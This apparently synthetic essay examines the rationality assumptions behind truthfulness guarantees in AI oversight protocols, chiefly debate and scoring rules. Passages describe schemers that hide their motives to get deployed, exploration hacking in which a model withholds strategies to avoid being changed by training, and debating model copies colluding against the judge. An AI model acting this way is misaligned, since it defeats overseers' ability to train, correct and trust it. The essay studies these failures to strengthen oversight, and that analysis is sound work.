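# Hidden rationality assumptions in truthfulness guarantees for AI oversight protocols

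## What the guarantees promise and what they assume about an agent

An oversight protocol is a set of rules by which a judge questions, scores or rewards AI systems more capable than the judge. Researchers design these protocols because people increasingly give AI systems work that nobody can check in full, such as a long research project or a large body of code, and training a system well depends on telling its good work from its bad. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Several protocols have a truthfulness guarantee, which is a proof or argument that honest reporting is an agent's best strategy under the rules. These guarantees draw on game theory and the theory of choice under uncertainty, and they rely on those theories' assumptions about how an agent ranks uncertain rewards.

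*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that has the main parts of such a guarantee. An AI system, Alice, has written a social-science paper that relies on a certain statistical assumption. The judge would accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers in the field were correct and supported it, but cannot read them all. Alice reports that two thirds do. A second system, Bob, picks one paper at random from Alice's list of supporting papers, and the judge examines only that one. If there is no such majority, at least a sixth of all the papers, the gap between two thirds and a half, must be on Alice's list wrongly. Bob's pick therefore exposes the lie with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, and ten independent checks would all miss it less than 6% of the time. An honest Alice always passes.

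The rules also stop Alice from relying on a narrow margin. If Alice reports that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, one bad paper overturns the conclusion, and a random pick might find that paper only one time in fifty. Bob can point out this weakness, and Alice then loses at once.

This protocol is a form of debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems. Two systems take turns making short statements, a human picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The judge may need to check very little. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and gives the counts for the two halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts is false too. Bob names it, that half is split again, and the process repeats until the dispute is only about whether a single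 number is prime. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting.

Prediction markets and scoring schemes reward forecasters according to how events turn out, a market through the price of contracts and a scoring scheme through a formula. Where nobody will learn the answer, a protocol can reward agreement instead. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) describes a scheme that rewards a model's answer to the extent that it helps a third model predict what another model answered. If it raises the probability the third model gives to that other answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Consistency schemes reward one model for answers that fit together, such as probabilities of an event and its opposite that add up to one. In recursive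 reward modelling, people judge each new, stronger system with help from AI assistants they have already trained.

All of these guarantees are narrow. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) separates honesty about the claim being assessed from the safety of the whole interaction. A debater can be truthful about the claim and still slip the judge information that the protocol's rules don't control.

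### The step that usually goes unstated

The arguments for these protocols share a form. The protocol assigns chances of reward to each possible report, the agent ranks those chances in some way, and the honest report ranks highest, so the agent makes it. In Alice's case, honesty brings a sure win and lying brings at most a 3/4 chance of one. Concluding that Alice tells the truth also requires assuming that she prefers the sure win. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption, but it is about Alice and does not follow from the protocol's rules.

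An example in Bonanno's (2015) game theory textbook shows how easy it is to assume the ranking without noticing. In a television game, Sarah and Steven each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, the thief gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never pays Sarah less than splitting and sometimes pays her more, but concluding that she should steal assumes that she cares only about her own money. If she likes fairness and would rather see Steven win than nobody, she does better by splitting, whatever Steven does. Bonanno calls the table of choices and prizes a game-frame, and uses "game" only for a frame together with the players' preferences. An oversight protocol is a game-frame in this sense, so a truthfulness guarantee, which is a claim about a game, also depends on what the players are assumed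 to prefer.

The literature on AI oversight mostly assumes, without comment, that agents try to maximize the score a protocol gives them. Irving and colleagues list "each agent maximizes their probability of winning" among the rules of debate, next to the order of turns. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) state the general standard that a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium of the game it induces leads to correct answers on almost all questions. The payoffs in their game are the number the verifier outputs, and their theorems bound its average. Qiu and colleagues likewise assume that the models receive their scores as payoffs.

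In game theory, a payoff is a number that already encodes a player's preferences, including their attitude to risk. The designer of a protocol controls only the reward. Treating that reward as the agent's payoff assumes that the agent cares about nothing else and ranks uncertain rewards by their average.

Work on forecasting is more careful about what it assumes of an agent. A strictly proper scoring rule is a formula under which only reporting one's true belief gives the highest average reward. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) restricts this guarantee to a "risk-neutral agent". In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) design rules for one class of agents that dislike risk.

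### Lotteries and the expected-utility axioms

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 3/4 chance of winning a debate and a 1/4 chance of losing it. A compound lottery has lotteries among its outcomes, so the final outcome is decided in stages. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Alice faces a lenient check, which gives her a 3/4 chance of winning, or a strict one, which gives her a 1/4 chance. Her overall chance of winning is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2, so the corresponding simple lottery is a 1/2 chance of winning and a 1/2 chance of losing.

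The standard theory of choice among lotteries goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. It imposes conditions, or axioms, on an agent's ranking of lotteries. Textbooks divide up the axioms slightly differently, but a common list has four.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Take 6 units of reward for certain against a 60% chance of 12. An agent with no preference here, and still none when the sure amount rises to 6.5, cannot be indifferent, or the extra half unit would have tipped it. It has no ranking of the pair.
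- Transitivity: an agent that ranks 5 for certain above a 50% chance of 11, and a 50% chance of 11 above a 10% chance of 60, also ranks 5 for certain above a 10% chance of 60. If its preferences run in a circle instead, there may be no report that it ranks highest.
- Continuity: with possible rewards of 0, 4 and 10, some probability *p* makes the agent indifferent between 4 for certain and a gamble that pays 10 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. An agent that refuses every gamble with any chance of ending at 0, however small, has no such *p*.
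- Independence: a preference between two lotteries survives mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. An agent that prefers 4 for certain to a 50% chance of 10 must prefer a 10% chance of 4 to a 5% chance of 10, because each of the new options is an old one diluted with nine parts of nothing.

Independence is the axiom with the best-known human counterexample. In a 1952 survey that Bonanno recounts, the economist Maurice Allais asked people with good training in probability to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $5 million, a 10% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most took the sure million. Most also preferred an 89% chance of $5 million to a 90% chance of $1 million. The second choice differs from the first only in that a 10% chance of $1 million is replaced by a 10% chance of nothing in both options. Under the axioms,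 the first answer implies that the value of $1 million is more than 89/90 of the way from the value of nothing to the value of $5 million, and the second implies that it is less.

Another assumption is reduction, which means that the agent values a compound lottery only by the overall probabilities of its final outcomes. A 50% chance of entering a draw that has a 50% chance of winning 10 units is then worth the same as a single draw with a 25% chance of winning 10 units. An agent that would give up 2 units for the single draw but only 1.5 for the staged one violates reduction.

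Textbooks often don't list this assumption because it is already built into their setup. In Bonanno's version, the agent ranks only simple lotteries, and the independence axiom replaces each compound lottery with its simple counterpart, so the framework cannot describe an agent that cares about the stages. For oversight, it is useful to keep this assumption separate from independence. Many protocols run in stages, with one random draw to choose the item for checking and further chance in the check itself. An agent could satisfy every axiom for single-stage lotteries and still dislike an extra stage.

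Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a ranking satisfies these conditions, one can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher average utility. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. One way to construct them is to assign 1 to the best outcome, 0 to the worst, and the probability *p* from the continuity axiom to each outcome in between. If the agent is indifferent between 4 for certain and a 60% chance of 10, the utility of 4 is 0.6.

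That agent prefers 4 for certain to a 50% chance of 10, even though the gamble pays 5 on average, because its utility for 4 is 0.6 and its expected utility for the gamble is 0.5. It is risk-averse, yet it satisfies every axiom. A risk-neutral agent, which ranks uncertain rewards only by their average, would give 4 a utility of 0.4 and take the gamble. The theorem allows both attitudes, and Bonanno adds that being rational does not require any particular attitude to risk. A proof that honesty maximises average reward therefore needs risk neutrality as an extra premise to show that even an agent with coherent preferences will prefer honesty.

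One important exception is that attitude to risk makes no difference when the only outcomes are a win and a loss and the agent prefers to win. The utilities are then 1 and 0, so average utility is the probability of winning. But this holds only if the agent cares about nothing except winning. The theorem assigns utilities to outcomes, and two outcomes with the same reward can have different utilities for an agent that also cares about something else, as the fair-minded Sarah does.

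### Three kinds of equilibrium

With several agents, the best report can depend on what the others do, so anyone stating a guarantee has to specify which combination of strategies they expect. An invented example will help distinguish the concepts. An answerer either tells the truth or lies, and a checker either checks or does not. Checking lowers the checker's payoff by 1, and an undetected lie lowers it by 4. Each cell gives the answerer's payoff, followed by the checker's.

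| | Checks | Does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 5, −1 | 5, 0 |
| Lies | 0, −1 | 10, −4 |

In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, every player uses a strategy that does at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do. The answerer in the table has no such strategy, because lying is better when nobody checks. If the payoff for truth rose from 5 to 11, honesty would be dominant and the answerer could ignore the checker.

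A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains, on average, by switching alone. Here, one player checks half the time and the other lies a quarter of the time. At those rates, lying and telling the truth both have an average payoff of 5, and checking and not checking both have an average loss of 1. So a Nash equilibrium can include a good deal of lying.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy; the other, the follower, observes it and responds optimally; and the leader chooses its commitment with that response in mind. Suppose the checker leads and commits to checking 55% of the time. A lie now pays 4.5 on average, so the answerer tells the truth, and the checker pays 0.55 on average where it lost 1 before. (Anything just above half would do, and would cost the checker a little less.)

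Dominance requires the least of the players, since none of them needs beliefs about the others. Nash equilibrium requires each player to respond to what the others actually do, and if there are several equilibria, the players must all settle on the same one. Stackelberg equilibrium requires even more. The leader must make a commitment that the follower can observe, and the follower must be able to work out a best response to anything the leader does. The leader must also foresee those responses, including responses to strategies it never uses.

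The guarantees for AI oversight use a wide range of solution concepts. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy in their debate. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of debate both sides would try to tell the truth. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player averages over what the others might privately know, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice, who presents the argument, is the leader. Their proof finds a good strategy for Bob by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, which works only once Alice's strategy is fixed.

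Li and colleagues, an overlapping team, count the move from Stackelberg to dominance as a main advance, partly because they think training toward a dominant strategy is much more stable. They give no experiment to support this, but it is plausible because a debater with a dominant strategy has a fixed target, while a follower's target changes whenever the leader's strategy does.

The guarantee still needs an assumption about how the answerer ranks lotteries. If the numbers in the table are rewards and the answerer likes risk, so that its utility is the square of its reward, then telling the truth gives it a utility of 25. Lying under the 55% checking rule gives it an expected utility of 0.45 × 100 = 45, so it lies.

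### Two readings of a guarantee

So far "agent" has meant something with preferences. On an incentive reading of a guarantee, such an agent understands the protocol and reports honestly because honesty gets it what it wants. On a selection reading, a training algorithm runs the protocol many times and adjusts a model toward whatever behaviour scored well. The resulting policy is honest because honest policies scored best, and the model need not have preferences or understand the protocol. Qiu and colleagues offer both readings when they say that models move toward honesty if developers train them on the scores, or if the models themselves reason, while answering, about how to maximise the scores.

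Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask what it could mean for an AI system to have preferences. Taken literally, the preferences might be the rewards from training, though Bergemann and colleagues concede that those rewards are so complicated that what a system ends up preferring is often opaque. Or "preferences" might be shorthand for coherent behaviour, meaning that the system acts as if it were maximising some utility. Even this modest notion assumes the axioms, because they describe that kind of coherence.

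On the selection reading, the axioms hold for the average score that training pushes up, but they need not hold for the model. Average scores are numbers, so ranking policies by them gives a complete and transitive order. An average is linear in the probabilities, so independence holds. It is the same whether chance resolves in one stage or two, so reduction holds, and risk neutrality holds by definition. Yet a policy selected in this way may still accept a 25% chance of reward when a prompt describes it as one draw and refuse it when the prompt describes it as two successive coin tosses, if nothing in training ever penalised the difference.

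The converse failure is an agent that satisfies every axiom but has the wrong utilities. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes three kinds of motive that, in a simple model of training, can be favoured equally. Some systems want reward or something close to it. Others, called schemers, want some later result and seek a high score because it gets them deployed. Others have a patchwork of narrow habits that together score well. In one of the paper's tests for separating motives that look alike during training, developers credibly offer high reward for a harmful act. A system that wants reward takes the offer, while one that wants lasting influence declines it to keep its motives hidden. A guarantee on the incentive reading covers the reward-seeker but not the schemer, even if the schemer is perfectly consistent.

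*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training an agent on reward need not even tend to make it want reward, so the two readings can differ. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward in training, such as reaching the goal or putting the trash in the can. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that set out to maximise it. Turner restricts the argument to one common class of training algorithms and is tentative about parts of it. The argument defeats the claim that reward-seeking is automatic, but it does not show that reward-seeking is rare, and Mallen and Shlegeris still count it among the motives that training favours most.

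Even risk neutrality, which looks secure when the objective is an average, can fail in practice on the selection reading. A reader explains why in a comment on the LessWrong post *Models don't get reward*. If two policies earn equal reward but one does terribly when the model executes it slightly worse, training is less likely to settle on the fragile one, because it favours broad regions of good performance over isolated points. This apparent caution comes from how the search works and would occur even in a system with no attitude to risk.

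The selection reading needs a premise about training rather than one about preferences. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out this premise as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. They separate the claim that the game rewards correctness from the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the game. They define that equilibrium over whole policies, meaning that neither debater could raise its expected payoff by having a different policy.

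The main threat they see to the claim about training is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some high-scoring strategy so that training never reinforces it. They say they do not yet know how to rule this out robustly. Exploration hacking also means that preferences still matter to some extent under the selection reading. A debater that withholds a winning counterargument to keep training from changing it gives up reward now for something it ranks higher, and its score can level off well short of the equilibrium the theorem describes.

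## Dominance in debates that end in a win or a loss

Researchers who call honesty "dominant" can mean any of three things, and each requires something different of the debater. An invented table of rewards helps to distinguish them. In this example, a debater submits one of four reports, and the judge then checks one of three items.

| Report | Item 1 checked | Item 2 checked | Item 3 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
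| A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Suppose a fair draw picks the item the judge checks. Report A has statewise dominance over B because it earns at least as much in every state of the world, which here means whichever item is drawn. A does not have statewise dominance over C, which earns more if the judge checks item 1. But A has stochastic dominance over C, because for every level of reward, A has at least as high a chance of reaching it. In ascending order, C's possible rewards are 1, 3 and 5, and A's are 2, 4 and 6. Neither relation holds between A and D. D earns 5 on average and A only 4, but D has a 2/3 chance of earning nothing, so the choice depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

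Now suppose an opponent picks the item. One strategy strategically dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do. A still dominates B in this sense, but it no longer dominates C, because C is the better report against an opponent who always picks item 1. Stochastic dominance depends on the odds of each item being picked, which an opponent can change.

Strategic and statewise dominance agree on this table only because each cell holds a fixed reward. For example, an erratic judge might ignore the arguments and roll a die, with an honest debater winning on 1 to 4 and a liar winning on 4 to 6. Honesty is then strategically dominant, because an honest debater has a 2/3 chance of winning and a liar has a 1/2 chance. But honesty is not statewise dominant, because on a 5 or 6 an honest debater loses where a liar would have won.

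An agent that prefers more reward to less will respect statewise dominance, provided its choice has no bearing on which state occurs. To respect stochastic dominance, it must also care only about how likely each reward is. An agent that especially hated doing badly on item 1 could sensibly choose C over A. But any agent that maximises the expected utility of its reward and prefers more reward to less will choose A over C, however cautious or bold it is.

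### Why attitude to risk drops out

If a debate can end only in a win or a loss, there are just two levels of reward, so strategies differ only in their chance of winning. A strategy with a higher chance stochastically dominates one with a lower chance. For an agent that prefers winning, dominance therefore ranks every pair of strategies, whatever the agent's attitude to risk, whereas it left A and D unranked in the table.

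The result also covers some agents that violate the expected-utility axioms. An agent that treats a 1% chance as 5%, and a 99% chance as 95%, can give the inconsistent answers that Allais collected. But it will still choose the strategy with the better chance of winning, provided its distorted chances rise whenever the true ones do.

The two remaining assumptions are that the debater wants to win and that it combines the probabilities of successive stages correctly, which is the reduction assumption. Suppose a lie survives each of two checks with probability 3/4, while an honest but difficult argument wins 60% of the time. The lie wins only 9/16 of the time, about 56%, so honesty is better. A debater that judged the lie by its 75% chance at each check would wrongly prefer the lie.

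Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, show how much a judge can learn from debaters who only want to be chosen. In their running example, two economists disagree about minimum wages. Of 40 historical cases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the judge has time to look at only four from each and doesn't know which side has more. One of their rules is to put all possible submissions in a random order, publish the order, and give the win to whoever submits the higher-ranked one. It is then a dominant strategy for each economist to submit their highest-ranked set of genuine cases, so neither needs any beliefs about the other. The stronger side can form 35,960 different sets of four and the weaker side only 70, so the weaker side would win about 0.2% of the time.

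Once the judge gives scores instead of naming a winner, a debater's attitude to risk can affect how it argues. Irving and colleagues considered letting the judge give Alice any score from −1 to 1, with Bob getting the opposite score. Their reason was that a debater who is losing under win-or-lose rules ought to gamble, as a Go player who is behind might start a large fight, and misleading the judge can be such a gamble. But scoring removes this incentive only for debaters that don't like risk too much. Suppose a losing debater can argue soberly and score −0.2 for certain, or add a confusing argument that scores 1 with probability 20% and −0.6 otherwise. The confusing argument is better if only wins count, but its average score is worse, at −0.28. A debater that likes risk, with a utility equal to the square of its score's distance from −1, still prefers the confusing argument, by 0.93 to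 0.64.

Scores also make the debaters' interests less opposed. If both dislike risk, both prefer a certain 0 to an even chance of 1 or −1, so both want a debate with less variable scores. With only wins and losses, anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

### The 2018 debate game

In the original game, each debater begins by stating an answer to the question. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater who switches answers during the debate admits defeat. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice can't rebut that, she loses, even if there is much more to say about beaches and weather, because a debate follows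 only one line through a vast tree of possible arguments.

Debate rewards truth over persuasion only if its central claim holds, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The formal support for this claim comes from complexity theory. The judge's decision can be written as H(q, x, y), which equals 1 if the judge finds for Alice after seeing question q, her statement x and Bob's reply y. Alice can be sure of winning if there is some x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that, if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play answers any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it is believed to go far beyond what the judge could solve alone in polynomial time.

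In this idealised game, the side with the right answer has a strategy that beats every reply, so honesty is dominant for that side. The theorem makes a strong assumption about ability, because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. For real systems, Irving and colleagues speak of Nash equilibrium, partly because a model with limited capacity can't work out everything that the debate's open record implies. They also need the two sides to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute.

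The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" built in the assumption that debaters try to win. Two players argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, to a judge that saw only the pixels they revealed. One player had to be honest and the other had to lie. The judge, a small image classifier, was right 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a six-pixel debate. Both players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. The result is therefore evidence that the honest player has an advantage when both sides maximise their chance of winning, but not evidence about whether a trained model would do so. The advantage also depended on the rules, since accuracy fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a particular false digit in advance.

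Debaters who meet every assumption about rationality can still mislead a judge solely because the judge runs out of time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple model in which each argument reveals one fact about the world and the judge updates correctly on it. Each debater's score rises as its answer gets closer to the judge's final belief and as its opponent's gets further away. Truth wins if each debater can reveal at least as many facts as the answer depends on, because either one can then reveal everything that matters. With less time, truth may not win. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 20 coins landed heads, and the debaters can reveal ten coins between them. The judge's belief stays at 50% whatever they reveal, so the best answer for both debaters is "50%", though the true answer is yes or no.

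### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Under its definition, an honest debater who does a realistic amount of computation must win more often than not against an opponent with unlimited computation. The judge should need only a few human judgements, however long the work under review.

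Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main protocol allows human judgements to vary from person to person. Suppose Alice reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and must exclude studies with clear flaws. For each study, she states the probability that a human would call it flawed, say 3/4. A random draw with that probability then decides whether the review treats the study as flawed, and she moves on. Bob can stop her at any step. If he does, human raters look at that one study, and Alice wins only if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest side wins at least 3/5 of the time and a dishonest side at most 2/5. The number of human judgements needed stays small only if slight shifts in individual judgements cannot add up to a large shift in the final answer.

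Winning at least 3/5 of the time against any opponent is not quite dominance, because a misleading argument might still do better against a weak opponent. The definition allows it to win 90% of the time where an honest argument wins 60%. The protocol can narrow this gap by taking the majority result of many debates. With 101 debates, the honest side wins at least about 98% of the time, so no other strategy can do better by more than about two percentage points.

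The protocol mostly requires ability from the debaters. They must predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may be asking too much, and the honest side must be able to write out reasoning that people could in principle check in full. The protocol also relies on questioning separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate. It makes random draws by adding two numbers between 0 and 1, one from a copy of each debater, and keeping the fractional part. The result is uniformly random if at least one of the numbers is and the two are independent. If both copies tend to pick 0.7, the result tends to be 0.4. The version that the team checked by computer avoids this problem by using an outside source of randomness.

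### Debate by fractional block sensitivity

When people could not check the work step by step, a liar may be able to produce an obfuscated argument, whose flaw the honest side cannot find in reasonable time. Prover-estimator debate was designed to address this problem, and the protocol of Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems with a stronger guarantee. Before the debate starts, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, a limit on sensitivity and a number of levels. The protocol then runs as follows.

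1. Alice answers the original question yes or no.
2. She breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the agreed rule doesn't lead from those answers to her claim, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is over the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation. Alice has to break that sub-claim down in turn, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until they reach the last level.
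5. A human judges the final sub-claim. Alice wins if the human agrees with her about it, and Bob wins if not.

The measure in step 3 is fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that every set of sub-claims whose errors would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that meets this condition.

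In the majority example, suppose the field has 300 papers and Alice lists 200 as correct and supportive. At least 50 of the 200 must be wrong before the majority disappears. Giving each listed paper a weight of 1/50 means that every such set of errors has a weight of at least 1, and the weights total 200/50 = 4. Bob picks a paper with probability proportional to its weight, which gives him a 1/4 chance of exposing a lie. If Alice instead lists 50 papers out of 99, a single error removes the majority, so each listed paper needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. An argument that fails if any of its 99 steps fails has a sensitivity of 99.

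The same reasoning works for any combining rule. If Alice's current claim is false, her errors among the sub-claims must be enough to overturn it, so their weight is at least 1 out of a total of at most 4. A false claim therefore leads to a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/4 at each level. With three levels, one run catches a lie with probability at least (1/4)^3 = 1/64. The judge can improve the odds of catching a lie by repeating the whole debate. The chance that a liar escapes 300 runs is at most (63/64)^300, or about 0.9%.

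Each run takes at most one human judgement. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, checking the full tree would take about 970,000 judgements (99 × 99 × 99). Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which can be queried but not inspected. When the sensitivity really is 4 at each of three levels, a protocol needs at least 63 judgements to be right 99% of the time.

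Bob's task is easier than in the 2018 game. He has to understand how the argument fits together, but he does not need to know which sub-claim is false. Alice's task is harder, since she must be able to answer every sub-claim and break the problem down in a way that stays under the sensitivity limit.

### In what sense honesty is dominant

If Alice can do this, honesty is a weakly dominant strategy for her. She wins every run whatever Bob does, and no strategy can do better. But if Bob never objects and steers toward sub-claims that Alice got right, a lie is also certain to win, so she has no reason to prefer the truth. Honesty is strictly better only if there is some chance that Bob follows the rules.

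Li and colleagues also call the prescribed strategy dominant for Bob, because he wins with overwhelming probability over many runs when Alice's answer is false. In a single run, though, a Bob who knows which sub-claims are false can win with probability much higher than 1/64 by going straight to them. Over 300 runs the prescribed strategy wins more than 99% of the time, so no other strategy can raise his chance of winning by as much as one percentage point. "Dominant" here means close to unbeatable after enough repetition. If an honest Alice is right, Bob loses whatever he does, so the prospect of winning gives him no reason to prefer one strategy to another.

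The size of Alice's advantage from honesty also matters. If she gets a separate reward for each run, a lie may win up to 63 times out of 64. Honesty still dominates, but an agent that rounds a 1/64 risk down to zero will treat the two as equally good. If her reward instead depends on surviving all 300 runs, honesty wins for certain and a lie has a chance below 1%, a difference that is much harder to misjudge.

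The theorem does not account for random errors by the judge, which become a problem when the debate is repeated. Li and colleagues model the human judge as giving one fixed answer to each question, and define the truth of a final sub-claim by that answer. Suppose real judges slip at random on 1% of the final sub-claims. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of 300 runs about 95% of the time, so convicting her on a single loss would punish honesty almost as often as lying. Counting losses could allow for these errors, but it would require distinguishing an honest Alice's 1% loss rate from a lying Alice's rate of about 2.5%, which takes many more runs.

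### When the opponent is a copy

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters, so that neither is stronger. Dominance reasoning compares a debater's options while holding the opponent's choice fixed, which may not be the right comparison when the opponent is a copy of the debater.

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Say two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so defecting is strategically dominant. But two exact copies in the same position will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each, and cooperation looks better.

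Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is sound. Kovařík et al. (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, describe the link between the players as direct but not causal, and note that accepting the argument generally depends on taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the second one behind. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since your choice cannot change what is in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, since people who do so usually get the million. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyzes the puzzle and defends the causal answer for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is to defect.

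Many current models don't reason by dominance when they believe the other player is similar to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a Prisoner's Dilemma along with a score for how similar they were to the other player. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the score rose from 0% to 100%, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, completing the change at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of the time when the score was 80%, and it never cooperated at higher scores.

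These models' written reasoning mostly appealed to their own payoff rather than to kindness, and as the score rose it relied increasingly on the idea that similar players choose alike. Each figure comes from only ten samples, and none of the study's five games resembles a debate, because in all of them both players can gain from cooperating. Still, Kundu and colleagues cite evaluations by Anthropic in which more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory, so models may continue to reason this way as they improve.

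The usual argument that copies of a model have no incentive to collude in a debate is that the game is zero-sum. A model that spots a flaw in its copy's argument might reason that if it stays silent, its copy will do the same when the roles are reversed, and neither one's lies will be exposed. But each debate has one winner, so two copies that take each role equally often win half their debates whether or not they expose each other. Kundu and colleagues prove that exact copies who expect each other to reason alike will settle on the shared strategy with the highest payoff when everyone uses it. In a symmetric zero-sum game, all shared strategies have the same payoff, so the copies gain nothing by both staying silent. They also gain nothing by taking turns to win over a long series of debates, because the total number of wins is fixed.

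The reply works only if the rewards stay strictly opposed. Suppose a well-meant rule change makes both sides lose if the judge ends up confused. A debater with an even chance of winning notices a flaw in the opponent's argument that is hard to explain. Pointing it out has a 10% chance of confusing the judge, and otherwise raises the debater's chance of winning to 55%. Speaking up then wins only 0.9 × 55% = 49.5% of the time, so the debater stays quiet. If a coin toss settled confused debates instead, speaking up would win 54.5% of the time. Irving and colleagues reject rewarding both sides for apparent honesty on similar grounds, because the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. Copies have an advantage here because they should agree on the odds if they have seen the same evidence, whereas debaters with different beliefs might both welcome a confused judge, each expecting to benefit.

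The zero-sum reply shows that copies gain nothing from colluding, but by the same calculation they gain nothing from honesty either. Suppose a debater who exposes a lie always beats one who stays silent, and two debaters who do the same thing each win half the time. If one debater switches from silence to exposure, and its opponent also switches with probability *b*, the first debater's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 1 − *b*/2. The gain is (1 − *b*)/2, which is 50 percentage points for unrelated opponents, 2.5 points when *b* is 95%, and zero for exact copies. Exposure is therefore the better choice unless the debaters are exact copies.

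In the protocol of Li and colleagues, this problem affects Bob more than Alice. An honest Alice with a true answer is certain to win, so she can't do better by lying, however her choice is linked to Bob's. But if Bob regards his choice as settling what all his copies do, he expects any gain from catching lies as Bob to be cancelled by an equal loss when he plays Alice. His chance of winning is then the same whether or not he looks for the lie, so anything else he cares about, even slightly, can decide whether he looks.

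## Risk neutrality in scoring rules and prediction markets

An agent's attitude to risk does not matter in win-or-lose debates because they have only two levels of reward. But a judge who wants a probability, such as the chance that a program contains a serious flaw, usually rewards the agent on a sliding scale, and the agent's attitude to risk then affects what it reports.

Let x be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, and let s(r, x) be the payment to an agent that reports the probability r. An agent that believes the probability is p has an expected payment of p·s(r, 1) + (1 − p)·s(r, 0). The rule s is proper if, for every p, reporting r = p gives the highest expected payment, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one.

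The most popular rule is quadratic: s(r, x) = 1 − (r − x)². Its average payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero at r = p and negative everywhere else, so the rule is strictly proper. But the incentive is weak near the truth. An agent that believes 0.75 and reports 0.70 loses only 0.0025 on average, out of a maximum payment of 1.

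Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the payment is 1 − |r − x|, which falls in proportion to the error, an agent that believes the probability is 0.6 expects 0.52 from reporting honestly and 0.6 from reporting 1.

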